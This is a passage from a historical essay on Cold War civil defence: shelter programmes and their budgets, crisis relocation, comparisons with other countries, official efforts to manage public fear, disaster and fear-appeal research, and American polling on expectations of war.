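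The table gives some of the budgets Blanchard reports, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The years from 1965 on are budget years.

| Request | Asked for | Granted by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| First FCDA request, 1951 | 403 | 31.75 |
| Kennedy's addition, 1961 | 207.6 | 207.6 |
| 1965 | 358 | 105.2 |
| 1969 | 77.3 | 60.5 |
| 1977 | 76 | 87 |
| 1983 | 252 | 147.8 |
| 1984 | 253 | 169 |

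According to OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, federal officials had marked about 118,000 buildings as fallout shelters by 1971 but did not replace expired supplies. By 1979 the United States had identified more than enough shelter space for everyone, but people could not survive for two weeks in a shelter without water. The government planned to stock the shelters during a crisis.

### Why so few families built a shelter

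Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that 72 percent of Americans told Gallup in 1960 that they would favour a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. Two years later, only 1.4 percent of the 3,514 adults in a Michigan State University survey had a fallout shelter, according to Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters*. That is about 50 people, so the true figure could easily have been 1 or 2 percent.

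The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gallup asked about shelters paid for collectively and open to anyone, and a person could sensibly want those without wanting to build one at home. In the Michigan survey, 52 percent agreed that parents had a duty to protect their children by building a shelter, which is harder to reconcile with how few people built one.

Cost is the best-supported explanation. In the same survey, 67 percent thought shelters cost more than most families could afford, and 75 percent said they would accept one if the government built it free. But it is easy to accept a free shelter in an interview, and many families could afford the cheapest designs. In 1959 the government had published plans for a concrete-block basement shelter that owners could build themselves with an estimated $150 to $200 of materials. The plans were no use to tenants or families without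 a basement, but their low cost suggests that for some homeowners the obstacle was partly effort, or a belief that only an expensive shelter would be worth having.

Many people also doubted that they would survive an all-out nuclear war. A few months after the Cuban crisis, 52 percent told Gallup that their chances were poor, and only 5 percent called them very good. But in the Michigan survey, 85 percent rejected the idea that an attack would make rebuilding the country impossible, and 79 percent expected law and order to return. A city dweller who held both views could reasonably decide that a fallout shelter was a poor investment.

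Trust in deterrence probably mattered more to officials than to householders. *Civil Defense Home Shelters*, a study that argues for a national programme in the 1990s, gives more than 30 years of successful deterrence as the main argument against one. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports that 91 percent of 1,595 American adults surveyed rejected a similar argument, that civil defence was unnecessary because no enemy would dare attack. FEMA paid for the survey, which came 25 years after the shelter debate, but so large a majority does not suggest that confidence in deterrence kept most people from building shelters.

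According to Gizmodo, 59 percent of respondents in the Michigan survey agreed that an owner would have to protect a shelter from neighbours trying to break in. Only 24 percent thought neighbours would laugh at the owner or think him crazy. Public shelters avoided the problem of turning people away, which may be one reason the idea was so popular. Yet people did not necessarily intend to keep others out, as 72 percent of those with a basement in Nehnevajsa's survey said they would share it as a fallout shelter.

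Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another, for example by comparing families who could afford a shelter with otherwise similar families who could not. Few respondents objected to shelters on principle; 7 percent thought it cowardly to build one, and another 7 percent thought it wrong in the eyes of God.

### Crisis relocation

American planners returned to evacuation in the 1970s. Under their new approach, crisis relocation, city populations would move to the countryside in the days before an expected attack, instead of waiting for radar to detect one. In 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger argued for planning such evacuations because they could save lives if an attack seemed imminent, and would let the United States respond in kind if the Soviet Union tried to intimidate it by evacuating Soviet cities first.

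By 1977, most states were drawing up plans to evacuate the inhabitants of likely targets to rural "host" areas, where officials had looked for buildings that would protect against fallout. FEMA counted most metropolitan areas with at least 50,000 people as possible targets. It advised families to take two weeks' food, important papers, and a shovel and other tools for improvising a shelter when they arrived.

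Getting people out by road was perhaps the smallest difficulty, since, as OTA pointed out, large numbers of Americans left the cities every holiday weekend. Holiday travellers could rely on open shops and soon went home, but evacuees might need food, water and shelter for weeks in towns that lacked enough for them. The government would also have to recognise the crisis several days before the attack and decide to halt much of the economy. If it ordered the evacuation too early, people might return home before the attack, and if it waited too long, they might be caught on the road with less protection than in their own basements.

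The public was willing to evacuate but doubted there would be time. In Nehnevajsa's survey, 73 percent said they would leave if the president advised it, and 91 percent said they would take evacuees into their homes. But 57 percent did not think there would be enough time, and 38 percent expected no warning at all.

President Reagan's administration asked for $252 million for civil defence in 1983, the first instalment of a seven-year programme costing $4.2 billion. The House Appropriations Committee said it did not believe crisis relocation would work, and Congress approved little more than half the money. FEMA then presented evacuation and shelter as preparations for hurricanes, chemical spills and reactor accidents as well as war. The two House subcommittee chairmen responsible thought FEMA had changed little except the wording.

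### What other countries built

Britain relied at first on volunteers. In 1949 the government formed the Civil Defence Corps, which trained them in rescue, first aid and running emergency services. It disbanded the Corps in 1968 to save money, and most planning then took place inside government. Officials prepared a set of leaflets and short films called *Protect and Survive*, to be released only when war seemed near. In 1980, after press reports had drawn attention to the campaign, the government put its booklet on sale. The booklet advised families to lean doors against an inner wall, pile earth or sand on them and stay inside for 14 days. It became a target for the peace movement. Ministers planned a national civil defence exercise, Hard Rock, for 1982, but had to call it off because so many local councils refused to take part. The government responded in 1983 with regulations that required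 councils to plan and train.

The Soviet government made some civil defence training compulsory for all citizens, according to OTA, rather than depending on volunteers or elected councils. Its civil defence organisation was believed to have more than 100,000 permanent staff. Planners assigned each city dweller to a collective farm and gave the farmers lists of the people they were to take in. Even so, the CIA reported in 1978 that apathy and bureaucratic problems hampered the programme. It estimated that blast shelters had room for nearly all of the leadership, about 110,000 people, but for only 10 to 20 percent of the urban population. Soviet planners also went on concentrating industry, although their own civil defence texts recommended dispersing it. The Kama River truck and car plant covered an area the size of Manhattan and made about a fifth of the country's motor vehicles.

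Switzerland came closest to sheltering everyone. A 1963 federal law required anyone building a new house to include a shelter or, in some cases, contribute to a public one. The country now has about nine million places, slightly more than one for each inhabitant. Finland has required shelters in larger buildings since the 1950s and can shelter about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Sweden built some 64,000 shelters, with places for about seven million people, before it stopped building more after the Cold War. In peacetime, many of these shelters are used as storerooms, car parks or sports halls.

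Such laws worked because they applied to ordinary construction. Builders added the shelter while the foundations were open, which costs much less than digging one later, and the expense became part of the price of the house. Shelter building therefore did not depend on how frightened families were or on parliament finding the money each year. But the method is slow. Atomic Archive's text of the OTA study estimates that protecting American cities this way could take up to 20 years. The United States never kept to one policy for that long. In the 25 years after 1950, it went from city shelters to evacuation, then to fallout shelters and back to evacuation.

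Explaining why the Swiss had shelters and Americans did not therefore doesn't require assuming that the Swiss were more afraid. In 1960 most Americans already said they wanted compulsory public shelters, but their institutions did not turn that wish into law. Fear did affect the budget briefly. Congress gave Kennedy everything he asked for during the Berlin crisis, but the next year, when he asked for $695 million, it granted about half of what it had given him during the crisis. In Switzerland the shelter obligation continued after a crisis ended.

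The comparison cannot show that institutions were the only cause. Switzerland was rich, had long required men to serve in a militia and was less likely than the United States to be a main target, so fallout shelters made more sense there. No survey in the early 1960s used the same questions to measure fear among Swiss, Finnish, Soviet and American citizens. The Swiss may have accepted the law because they were more worried, or because they trusted the government that proposed it.

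### Whether civil defence saves lives or makes war likelier

Blanchard concludes that every American government study published between 1945 and 1974 found that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives. Blanchard worked for the agency that ran the programme, and the finding depends on assumptions about what an enemy would attack and how well people would carry out the plans. Two American agencies that studied Soviet civil defence in 1978 showed how much these assumptions matter.

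The CIA estimated that a worst-case attack could kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens, but that a week of preparation could reduce this to the low tens of millions. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was less optimistic, estimating 25 to 35 million deaths after an evacuation and some 50 million if the United States aimed at the evacuees. The Office of Technology Assessment reports another ACDA estimate of 70 to 85 million deaths, even after a completely successful evacuation, if the United States used its reserve weapons against people and exploded them at ground level to create more fallout.

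Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how well evacuees would be protected from fallout. ACDA assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of them would have little protection. A study by the aircraft manufacturer Boeing estimated that, if city dwellers had walked away from the cities for a day, an attack would kill 27 percent of the Soviet population without dug shelters and 4 percent with them. In American trials, families with tools and instructions built adequate shelters in 24 to 36 hours, but they did not have to dig in frozen ground or mud, or compete with millions of other people for shovels.

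These estimates also leave out most of what would happen later. ACDA doubted that a ruined economy could support the evacuees and millions of injured people. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, made a similar objection to the American plan. Officials had suggested that crisis relocation could save 80 percent of the population, but Abrams estimated that no more than about 25 percent would survive once deaths from hunger, untreated injuries and social breakdown were counted. According to the summary of the OTA study, in Atomic Archive's copy, sheltering and evacuation could save lives, but it is unclear whether a programme based on them would be effective.

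Shelters would very probably have saved many people threatened only by fallout, because the physics is simple and the materials are cheap. The evidence that they would have saved most of a country's population in a full-scale war is much weaker. The outcome would have depended on the enemy's targets and on months of food and medical care that nobody had arranged.

Some critics argued that civil defence could make nuclear war more likely. If each side deters the other by being able to destroy its society, a government that protects its people weakens the other side's threat. That government may then take more risks, or its opponent may build more weapons to compensate. The same reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit defences against missiles. In the early 1980s, opponents of Reagan's civil defence programme accused him of trying to make plans for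 nuclear war seem credible to Moscow and acceptable to Americans.

Supporters replied that protection made the country harder to blackmail. President Jimmy Carter adopted this view in 1978, when he directed that civil defence should strengthen deterrence. Kennedy had said in 1961 that civil defence could not do this, and had justified it as insurance instead. That justification does not depend on any effect on the enemy, so it holds even if Carter was wrong.

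Critics often called civil defence both useless and dangerous. Both can be true only if leaders overestimate the protection it offers. American leaders had little reason for such confidence in 1984, when they were spending about 70 cents per person a year on it. The CIA estimated that matching the Soviet effort would cost about $3 billion a year, roughly 18 times what the United States was spending. Shelters in Switzerland or Finland could not undermine deterrence through false confidence either, because neither country had nuclear weapons.

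The objection is much more convincing when applied to crisis relocation. A permanent shelter looks the same throughout a crisis, but a government that suddenly empties its cities may appear to be preparing to attack, which gives its opponent a reason to strike before the evacuation is complete. Schlesinger's plan to respond in kind could have made this worse, because each side's precaution would have alarmed the other. In 1966 a group of former officials and scientists had already warned Johnson that a president might consider last-minute preparations too provocative to order. Neither superpower ever evacuated its cities in a crisis, so the argument has never been tested.

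Most Americans did not share the critics' fears. In Nehnevajsa's survey, 76 percent agreed that civil defence measures save many lives and 84 percent rejected the claim that they could provoke a nuclear war. Support for spending depended heavily on the wording of the question. Only 34 percent wanted to spend more on "preparedness programs", but 68 percent did when the phrase was "protecting people from nuclear war".

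### The revival of civil defence

Many European governments ran down their shelters after 1990 and began to reconsider after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Sweden had started earlier and in 2018 sent every household a brochure on what to do in a crisis or war, reviving a series that dated from the Second World War. A new edition in November 2024 went to more than five million households. It covers water, food, heating, alarms and false information, and tells people to take cover from nuclear weapons as they would in an air raid. It adds that radiation falls sharply after a couple of days, as the seven-ten rule predicts.

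Germany has much more to rebuild, because its federal and state governments decided in 2007 to give up the country's public shelters. Fewer than 600 remained, with room for about 480,000 people, or roughly one in 175 residents. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, the head of the federal civil protection office, proposed to create a million places quickly by adapting tunnels, underground stations, car parks and basements. Kennedy's engineers did something similar in 1961, also because building enough new shelters would have taken too long. Poland's approach is closer to the Swiss one. Since the beginning of 2026, it has required developers of many new buildings to design underground floors and garages so that people can shelter there.

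The European Union's preparedness strategy, which the European Commission published in March 2025, covers floods, pandemics and cyberattacks as well as war. It encourages households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. The Commission did not choose that period with fallout in mind, and Cold War governments told people to prepare for two weeks. But by the seven-ten rule, someone in the open would receive more than four-fifths of the two-week exposure in the first three days, so 72 hours of supplies would still help people stay inside while the radiation was most dangerous.

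Most of the new European plans respond to the threat of conventionally armed missiles and drones, which Russia has used against Ukrainian cities. People need to reach shelter from these attacks within minutes and may leave after an hour or two. Fallout usually allows more time to get inside but requires a much longer stay. A car park that is suitable for sheltering from a conventional attack may lack the water, toilets and clean air that people need while sheltering from fallout.

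The United States still issues advice on fallout but has no national shelter programme. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, revised in 2022, mainly considers a ten-kiloton explosion at ground level in a city, far smaller than the attacks that worried planners in the Cold War. FEMA expects few survivors within half a mile (0.8 kilometres) of the explosion. It recommends that people with advance warning go to the middle or the basement of the nearest large building, and considers fallout most dangerous in the first hours and days. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* argues that Washington ended its old civil defence programme so abruptly that a new one would have little to build on, though a fresh start might free planners from outdated methods.

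## How governments tried to control fear

American civil defence officials in the 1950s tried to manage the public's feelings about nuclear war as well as its behaviour. They believed that too little fear would make people apathetic and lead them to ignore the drills, while too much would make them panic. They thought good training would keep people frightened enough to prepare but calm enough to follow instructions. Most of the evidence on this theory is American, and later research supports only part of it.

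### The official theory

The theory of how to control public fear took shape after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. According to *Fantastic City* (Masco, 2005), policymakers worried that people might give up or become too terrified to think, and that in either case they would not support a long Cold War. Masco draws on Guy Oakes's *The Imaginary War* (1994), which argues that officials distinguished nuclear terror, which paralyses people, from nuclear fear, which they can act on, and that civil defence was meant to turn terror into fear.

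Military psychiatry suggested how to control fear. Ghamari-Tabrizi, in *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, describes an Army conference in 1950 at which Joseph Bobbitt, of the new National Institute of Mental Health, went through the usual assumptions that anxious people grow calmer when they have a task they have trained for and that realistic information from an authority reassures them. Another participant, Frank Fremont-Smith, thought the country "relatively ripe for a panic reaction". He believed that some leaders had hardly any civil defence plans ready because fear had already paralysed them. If he was right, apathy could come from too much fear as well as too little, and frightening people further would not cure it.

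The fullest official version came from Project East River, a study that the FCDA, the Defense Department and the National Security Resources Board commissioned in 1951. Physics Today's *Project East River*, a news report from February 1953, describes a 1,000-page document by 88 scientists, educators, businessmen and government experts, who released only a third of it to the public. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, writes that the project's members warned that an attack would do much more damage than the public or even many officials realised, and admitted that the size of the problem made people feel that nothing could help. They responded by dividing the problem into parts small enough for someone to do something useful about each.

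This was reasonable advice for a frightened person, who could learn first aid without knowing how to rebuild a city, but it was weaker as a national plan. Even if fire crews, hospitals and welfare centres each had a workable plan, they would all need the same surviving roads, water and staff after an attack.

Val Peterson, head of the FCDA, took the theory to a mass audience in August 1953 with "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?", an article in *Collier's* magazine. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?* reprints long extracts. Peterson wrote that "panic is fissionable" and could set off a chain reaction more destructive than any explosive. He claimed that 90 percent of emergency measures would depend on preventing panic in the first 90 seconds, and imagined crowds pushing thousands of people into New York harbour. Readers could test their resistance to panic by counting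 crosses on the page, without a pencil, while an alarm clock rang. The article also told them to learn about enemy weapons, keep three days' food and water, buy a battery radio and build a shelter.

The extracts give no source for the 90 percent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it. Peterson's best evidence was that 1,600 people had died in a riverside park at Hiroshima when new arrivals forced them into the water. But people fleeing a burning city towards a river are not necessarily panicking, even if some die in the crush.

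Other officials doubted that the government could adjust fear so precisely. Peterson took part in the discussions of the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development and sent its report to President Eisenhower. The panel proposed a programme of "psychological defense" that would prepare the public by teaching it about nuclear war. Early in 1957 the National Security Council's planning staff objected that the programme might itself produce apathy or hysteria, or lead people to demand a preventive war or peace at any price.

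### Alert America and the Nevada houses

The FCDA began its first national campaign, Alert America, in June 1951. It wanted to teach the whole population basic self-protection and to recruit 15 to 20 million volunteers. Some would join an auxiliary police service whose duties, according to Oakes, included arresting or even shooting survivors who panicked, looted or rioted.

The campaign's main attraction was a travelling exhibition in three convoys, each with ten large trucks and trailers. Visitors saw films, models and a simulated atomic attack on an American city, and then learned how to protect themselves. The exhibition was advertised as "the show that may save your life" and as a chance to see "what atomic warfare is really like". In nine months of 1952 the convoys visited about 70 cities and drew 1.1 million people, fewer than one American in a hundred. The campaign reached many more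 through newspapers, radio, television and films such as *Duck and Cover*.

Television also showed the public real nuclear explosions. In March 1953 the government built two wooden houses in the Nevada desert, put mannequins in them and exploded a 16-kiloton bomb. The house 3,500 feet (1.1 kilometres) away collapsed in just over two seconds. The one at 7,500 feet (2.3 kilometres) was badly damaged but stayed standing. A larger test, Operation Cue, followed on 5 May 1955, with furnished houses, cars and electrical appliances donated by manufacturers. According to Masco, the department store J. C. Penney, which had supplied the clothes, then displayed the surviving mannequins around the country in their scorched outfits, with a sign reading "This could be you!"

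These tests followed the theory closely. The nearer house showed viewers why they should be afraid, and the farther one showed that distance and preparation could save them. The engineering results were real, but they came from small bombs. By the cube-root rule, the house that survived at 2.3 kilometres would have faced the same pressure about 22 kilometres from the 15-megaton explosion of March 1954. Operation Cue took place 14 months after that explosion, and its viewers could easily have misjudged how much of a city would survive.

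Officials continued to present nuclear war as manageable even after they began to warn about fallout. Oakes's 2013 review, *Mobilizing for World War III*, describes *Retrospect*, a CBS television series that the FCDA's successor agency sponsored. In one programme, a Kansas couple described spending seven days in a shelter with their eight children. The series treated fallout as a kind of household dust that families could clean up with ordinary products and a Geiger counter. It also assumed an attack on one city, although government planners expected attacks on dozens. Viewers could therefore suppose that water, transport and the police would still be available when they left their shelters.

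### The cabinet and *On the Beach*

The film *On the Beach*, based on Nevil Shute's 1957 novel, opened in December 1959. In both, a nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and people in Australia wait for the radiation to reach them. Many take suicide pills. The producer, Stanley Kramer, arranged for the film to premiere on the same day in American and foreign cities, including Moscow.

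The cabinet discussed the film on 11 December, with Vice President Richard Nixon in the chair because Eisenhower was abroad. According to the minutes quoted in *Fallout On the Beach*, Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defence, called the film "very harmful" because it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so undermined his agency's efforts to get people to prepare. The head of the United States Information Agency, which handled publicity abroad, said the government had no business criticising or suppressing a film but should avoid supporting its mistakes. But the White House had already privately asked the State Department to help discourage foreign ambassadors from backing a charity screening in Washington.

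The USIA sent its overseas posts a guide to answering questions about the film *On the Beach*. Posts were to say that a nuclear war in the north would not kill people in the southern hemisphere, and that the film's depiction of mass suicide misrepresented human nature. The Atomic Energy Commission prepared its own answers, citing a congressional study of a hypothetical war in which about 1,400 megatons exploded in the United States. The study estimated that 30 percent of Americans would die, and that civil defence could reduce this to 3 percent. The USIA sent a set of these answers to its posts on 30 December, according to Langbart (2025), in *More on preparing for the release of “On the Beach”*.

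The officials were right about the weapons that existed but less straightforward about the story, in which the warring countries use cobalt bombs. Neutrons from the explosion would turn the cobalt in such a bomb into cobalt-60, which takes five years to lose half its radioactivity. Ordinary fallout weakens a thousandfold in two weeks under the seven-ten rule, but a shelter with two weeks' food would be of little use against large amounts of cobalt-60. As far as anyone knows, no country has added a cobalt bomb to its arsenal. The physicist Ralph Lapp estimated that even without cobalt, an attack of 10,000 megatons, about seven times the congressional scenario, would kill 80 percent of unsheltered Americans within two months.

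Nobody seems to have measured whether *On the Beach* made people hopeless. The American diplomats' reports in *International Reaction to the Motion Picture “On the Beach”* (Langbart, 2022) mostly concern critics, who disagreed about the film. Six of nine in West Berlin wrote clearly unfavourable reviews, but those in Toronto were enthusiastic and mostly treated it as drama. The Reagan administration had to respond to another alarming film, *The Day After*, in 1983.

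### How people behave under threat

By the time Peterson wrote his article, military worries about panic had helped to create a field of research that would mostly contradict him. The Army Chemical Corps wanted to know how civilians would react to a gas or atomic attack. It could not test this directly, so it paid researchers to study accidents and natural disasters. The National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago assembled a team that could travel at short notice. Three days after a plane crashed into the crowd at an air show in Flagler, Colorado, in September 1951 and killed 20 people, the team was interviewing survivors, according to Atomic Skies' *Those Magnificent Men and their Atomic Machines* (2014).

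Charles Fritz and Eli Marks summarised the project in *The NORC Studies of Human Behavior in Disaster* (1954). They found that uncontrolled flight was rare. People who had just been through a tornado or an explosion usually looked for their families, helped the injured and tried to find out what had happened. Fritz later showed that far more people tend to rush towards a disaster area than away from it, so the people blocking the roads are often helpers and relatives.

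Enrico Quarantelli, who had worked on the same team, studied when panic does occur. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people disregard others and do not consider alternatives. Panic was most likely when people saw an immediate danger, thought they might soon be trapped and felt they could rely only on themselves. People who knew they had no way out, such as miners behind a rockfall, seldom panicked. By this account, panic after a nuclear attack would have been most likely at places such as a tunnel entrance or a closing shelter door, and fairly unlikely among survivors in open streets.

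Some of this evidence was available before Peterson wrote his article. American investigators had reported in 1945 and 1946 that German civilians kept working efficiently under bombing as long as they had the means to do so. At Hiroshima, thousands of people fled the fires but returned the next day to search for relatives. Two weeks later, 80 percent of the transport department's employees were back at work.

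The findings have limits. Quarantelli's definition is narrow, and by ordinary standards many of the people in these studies were terrified. The researchers also knew that a tornado was a poor stand-in for a nuclear war. Shirley Star, who led NORC's work, told the 1950 conference that no peacetime disaster would be like a wartime one, but she hoped that comparing many disasters would reveal what they had in common. In each of them, though, undamaged towns nearby could send help. Nobody knows how long people would keep cooperating if no help came and food ran out.

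False alarms show how people respond to the warning itself. *The Occasion Instant* (Mack and Baker, 1961) examined three, including the Oakland alert of May 1955 and the sirens that Chicago's fire commissioner sounded in September 1959 to celebrate a baseball victory. In all three cities, most people did not take cover. They looked for a harmless explanation or tried to confirm the warning through neighbours, the radio or the telephone.

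A much more convincing false alarm came at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, when mobile phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency announced on Twitter after 13 minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. People had good reason to believe the warning, because North Korea had been testing long-range missiles and Hawaii had recently resumed monthly tests of its attack siren.

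Many people were extremely frightened. They gathered their children in bathrooms and cupboards or telephoned relatives to say goodbye, and one man had a heart attack that he blamed on the alert. A widely shared video showed adults lowering children into a storm drain. Some people ran or drove too fast, but there was no mass stampede, and most tried to protect their families and find out more. Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read thousands of tweets about the alert. During the 38 minutes, people mostly shared the warning, tried to check it and expressed fear. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known what to do, and many no longer trusted the authorities.

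Fear persisted after the alert was corrected. In *This Is Not a Drill* (2020), Jones and Silver analysed some 1.2 million messages by nearly 15,000 Twitter users in Hawaii from the weeks before and after the alert. Expressions of anxiety rose throughout the 38 minutes before the correction and took longest to settle among people who had shown little anxiety before the alert. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and a false alert can only show how people react to the first stage of an attack. Still, the evidence from Hawaii, the older false alarms and the calm of most Americans during the Cuban crisis together suggest that officials should have worried less about panic and more about people who do not believe a warning or do not know how to act on it.

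### Whether fear makes people prepare

The best-known early experiment on fear and persuasion used talks about dental care. Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist who had written a study of civilians under bombing for the RAND Corporation, ran it with Seymour Feshbach and published it in 1953, the same year as Peterson's article. They divided the first-year class of a Connecticut high school into four groups of 50. Three groups heard different versions of a 15-minute illustrated talk, all with the same basic information and advice. The most frightening version included pictures of diseased mouths and warned that neglect could lead to cancer or blindness. A milder version described the same problems less vividly, and the mildest mentioned little more than cavities. The fourth group heard a talk on a different subject.

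Pupils reported how they cleaned their teeth a week before and a week after the talk. The table gives the share whose habits moved closer to the advice minus the share whose habits moved further away.

| Talk | Net improvement |
|---|---|
| Strong fear | 8% |
| Moderate fear | 22% |
| Mild fear | 36% |
| Different subject | 0% |

Pupils who heard the strong talk worried the most but changed their habits the least. Janis and Feshbach suggested that when advice does not relieve people's fear, they ignore the threat or play it down. This seemed to confirm the official view that too much fear is counterproductive. But the groups were small, the results relied on pupils' own reports, and brushing their teeth correctly may have seemed inadequate protection against cancer.

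Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, combined the results of about a hundred studies and found that stronger fear generally persuaded people more. Frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also learned about an action they believed would work and felt able to carry out. Without this belief, called efficacy, they were more likely to deny the danger or avoid thinking about it.

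*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, a frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 61st. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, but the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired. For *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and they found six. In these, more threat changed behaviour only if efficacy was high. The disagreement matters for civil defence because saying that you intend to build a shelter is much easier than building one.

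None of these analyses supports the idea that a moderate amount of fear works best. Officials spent much of their effort deciding how alarming a campaign should be, but its success probably depended more on whether people believed the recommended action would work. Project East River's small tasks were a sensible way to strengthen that belief, and Hoegh reasonably argued that a film in which nothing helps would discourage preparation. But hydrogen bombs made the advice less believable whatever its tone, and few families thought they could afford a shelter. Applying the research to nuclear war requires some caution because most of the experiments dealt with health risks such as smoking, for which people could check whether the advice worked.

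### Manipulation or an attempt to save lives

Oakes argues that the main purpose of civil defence was political. Deterrence worked only if Moscow believed that the United States would risk a nuclear war, and Americans would accept that risk only if they thought they could survive one. Civil defence therefore had to persuade them that they could survive, whether or not this was true. In the 2009 article *Life Underground*, Masco similarly argues that officials taught people enough about the danger to win their support but not enough to start a movement against the Cold War. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Singleton says outright that the aim was to create a false sense of security rather than to protect people.

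The strongest evidence for this view is what Eisenhower said in private. After Operation Alert 1955, in which planners assumed 8.2 million deaths, he told the cabinet that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" after such an attack. In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a study of two possible Soviet attacks. In one, the United States had a month's warning, but its losses were hardly smaller than in the other. The public exercises continued every year, and the White House controlled the news about them. In 1955 it kept reporters away from the officials' secret sites and supplied them with news from a press centre in Richmond, Virginia. Television executives helped to plan the coverage and suggested showing the president's closed-circuit conversations with the secret sites, because a demonstration that the government could still function would be "most reassuring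 to the American people".

Oakes concludes that civil defence was a deception, and adds a logical objection. Civil defence needs working roads, water supplies and institutions, so it is impossible if an attack destroys them and unnecessary if they survive. However, an attack could leave many towns standing but covered in fallout, and people there would need to know when to stay indoors. Eisenhower's doubts were about governing the country after an attack, so he could still have thought that sheltering in basements would save some citizens.

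Many officials probably also sincerely wanted to save lives. Much of their advice was physically sound, especially on fallout. Project East River's members told the public that it underestimated the danger, and the government published estimates of millions of deaths, which is hard to explain if the aim was to reassure people. Masco could reply that officials intended to cause some fear, but if both alarming and reassuring messages count as evidence of manipulation, almost nothing could count as evidence against it.

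Officials' motives are easier to judge from what they did when candour might have lost them public support. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publicly describe the danger of fallout until February 1955, nearly a year after the nuclear test that had revealed it, and did so under pressure from scientists and citizens' groups. People cannot protect themselves from a danger they do not know about, so the delay is hard to explain as an effort to save lives, though secrecy about weapon design may have played a part. Officials' response to the film *On the Beach* was more mixed. Hoegh's complaint that hopeless people do not prepare is consistent with a belief in shelters. In its guide, the USIA raised a different concern, that the film might lead audiences to favour "radical solutions" such as banning the bomb.

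Civil defence may have made people more afraid of nuclear war, even if officials meant it to make the danger tolerable. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer counts the government's heavy emphasis on civil defence among the causes of the period's nuclear anxiety.

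## What adults believed, felt and did

Officials mostly had to guess at the public reactions they planned for. Surveys provide better evidence. Most American adults thought a nuclear war was possible and expected it to be terrible, but they seldom thought about it and did almost nothing to prevent it or prepare for it. There is much less evidence from other countries.

### How many people expected a world war

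Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. The table gives, in percent, most of the results that Smith collected in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003).

| Date | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| March 1951 | 76 | 16 | 8 |
| December 1952 | 54 | 27 | 20 |
| April 1953 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
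| October 1953 | 56 | 27 | 18 |
| April 1957 | 35 | 49 | 17 |
| August 1959 | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| October 1959 | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| July 1960 | 47 | 39 | 15 |
| March 1961 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| September 1961 | 53 | 34 | 13 |
| April 1963 | 24 | 58 | 18 |
| June 1965 | 34 | 53 | 12 |

Expectations of war were highest during the Korean War. They fell for most of the 1950s, then rose again after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, only 5 percent of Gallup's respondents expected a world war within a year, the smallest share Gallup recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. Many people seem to have taken the peaceful outcome of the missile crisis as a sign that the superpowers would avoid war.

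Gallup changed its question about another world war several times. Until the spring of 1953 interviewers asked whether the United States would "find itself" in another world war within the next year, and then asked about the next five years. Later they usually asked whether "we are likely to get into" one within five years. In April 1957 they first said that everybody hoped there would not be another world war, then asked for the respondent's best guess.

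These changes in wording cannot explain the largest swings. Gallup used the early wording throughout the fall from 76 to 46 percent, and the later wording throughout the rise from 19 to 53 percent. Smaller movements are less certain. The increase from 46 to 56 percent during 1953 coincided with a change of wording, so it may not reflect a change of opinion. The jump between August and October 1959 is odd, because Khrushchev visited the United States in September and relations improved. That December, an unusually high 66 percent of Americans thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible.

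These percentages show how many people expected war, not how likely they thought it was. Someone who thought war 55 percent likely and someone who was certain of it would both answer yes. If everyone's estimate rose from 45 to 55 percent, the share answering yes could jump from zero to 100 percent. A better question is how likely people think war is. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1993) cites Gallup polls in which 52 percent of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. By 1989, 29 percent did.

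Fiske (1986) reports in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* that between 63 and 79 percent of Americans had believed since 1946 that any major war would involve nuclear weapons.

### The Cuban missile crisis in two Illinois towns

No national survey measured Americans' fear of war in the last week of October 1962. The best evidence comes from a study that NORC put together in a few days. In March 1962 its interviewers had tested a mental health questionnaire in four small Illinois communities. When the crisis began, they went back to the most prosperous and the poorest of the four, and between 27 October and 4 November they reinterviewed 547 of the 1,126 people there. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) reported the first results, and Smith later reanalysed them.

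The same people answered the same questions twice, so the researchers could see what had changed. The table shows the percentage who said they had experienced each thought or feeling in the previous week, except for the last row, which shows how people rated their lives in general.

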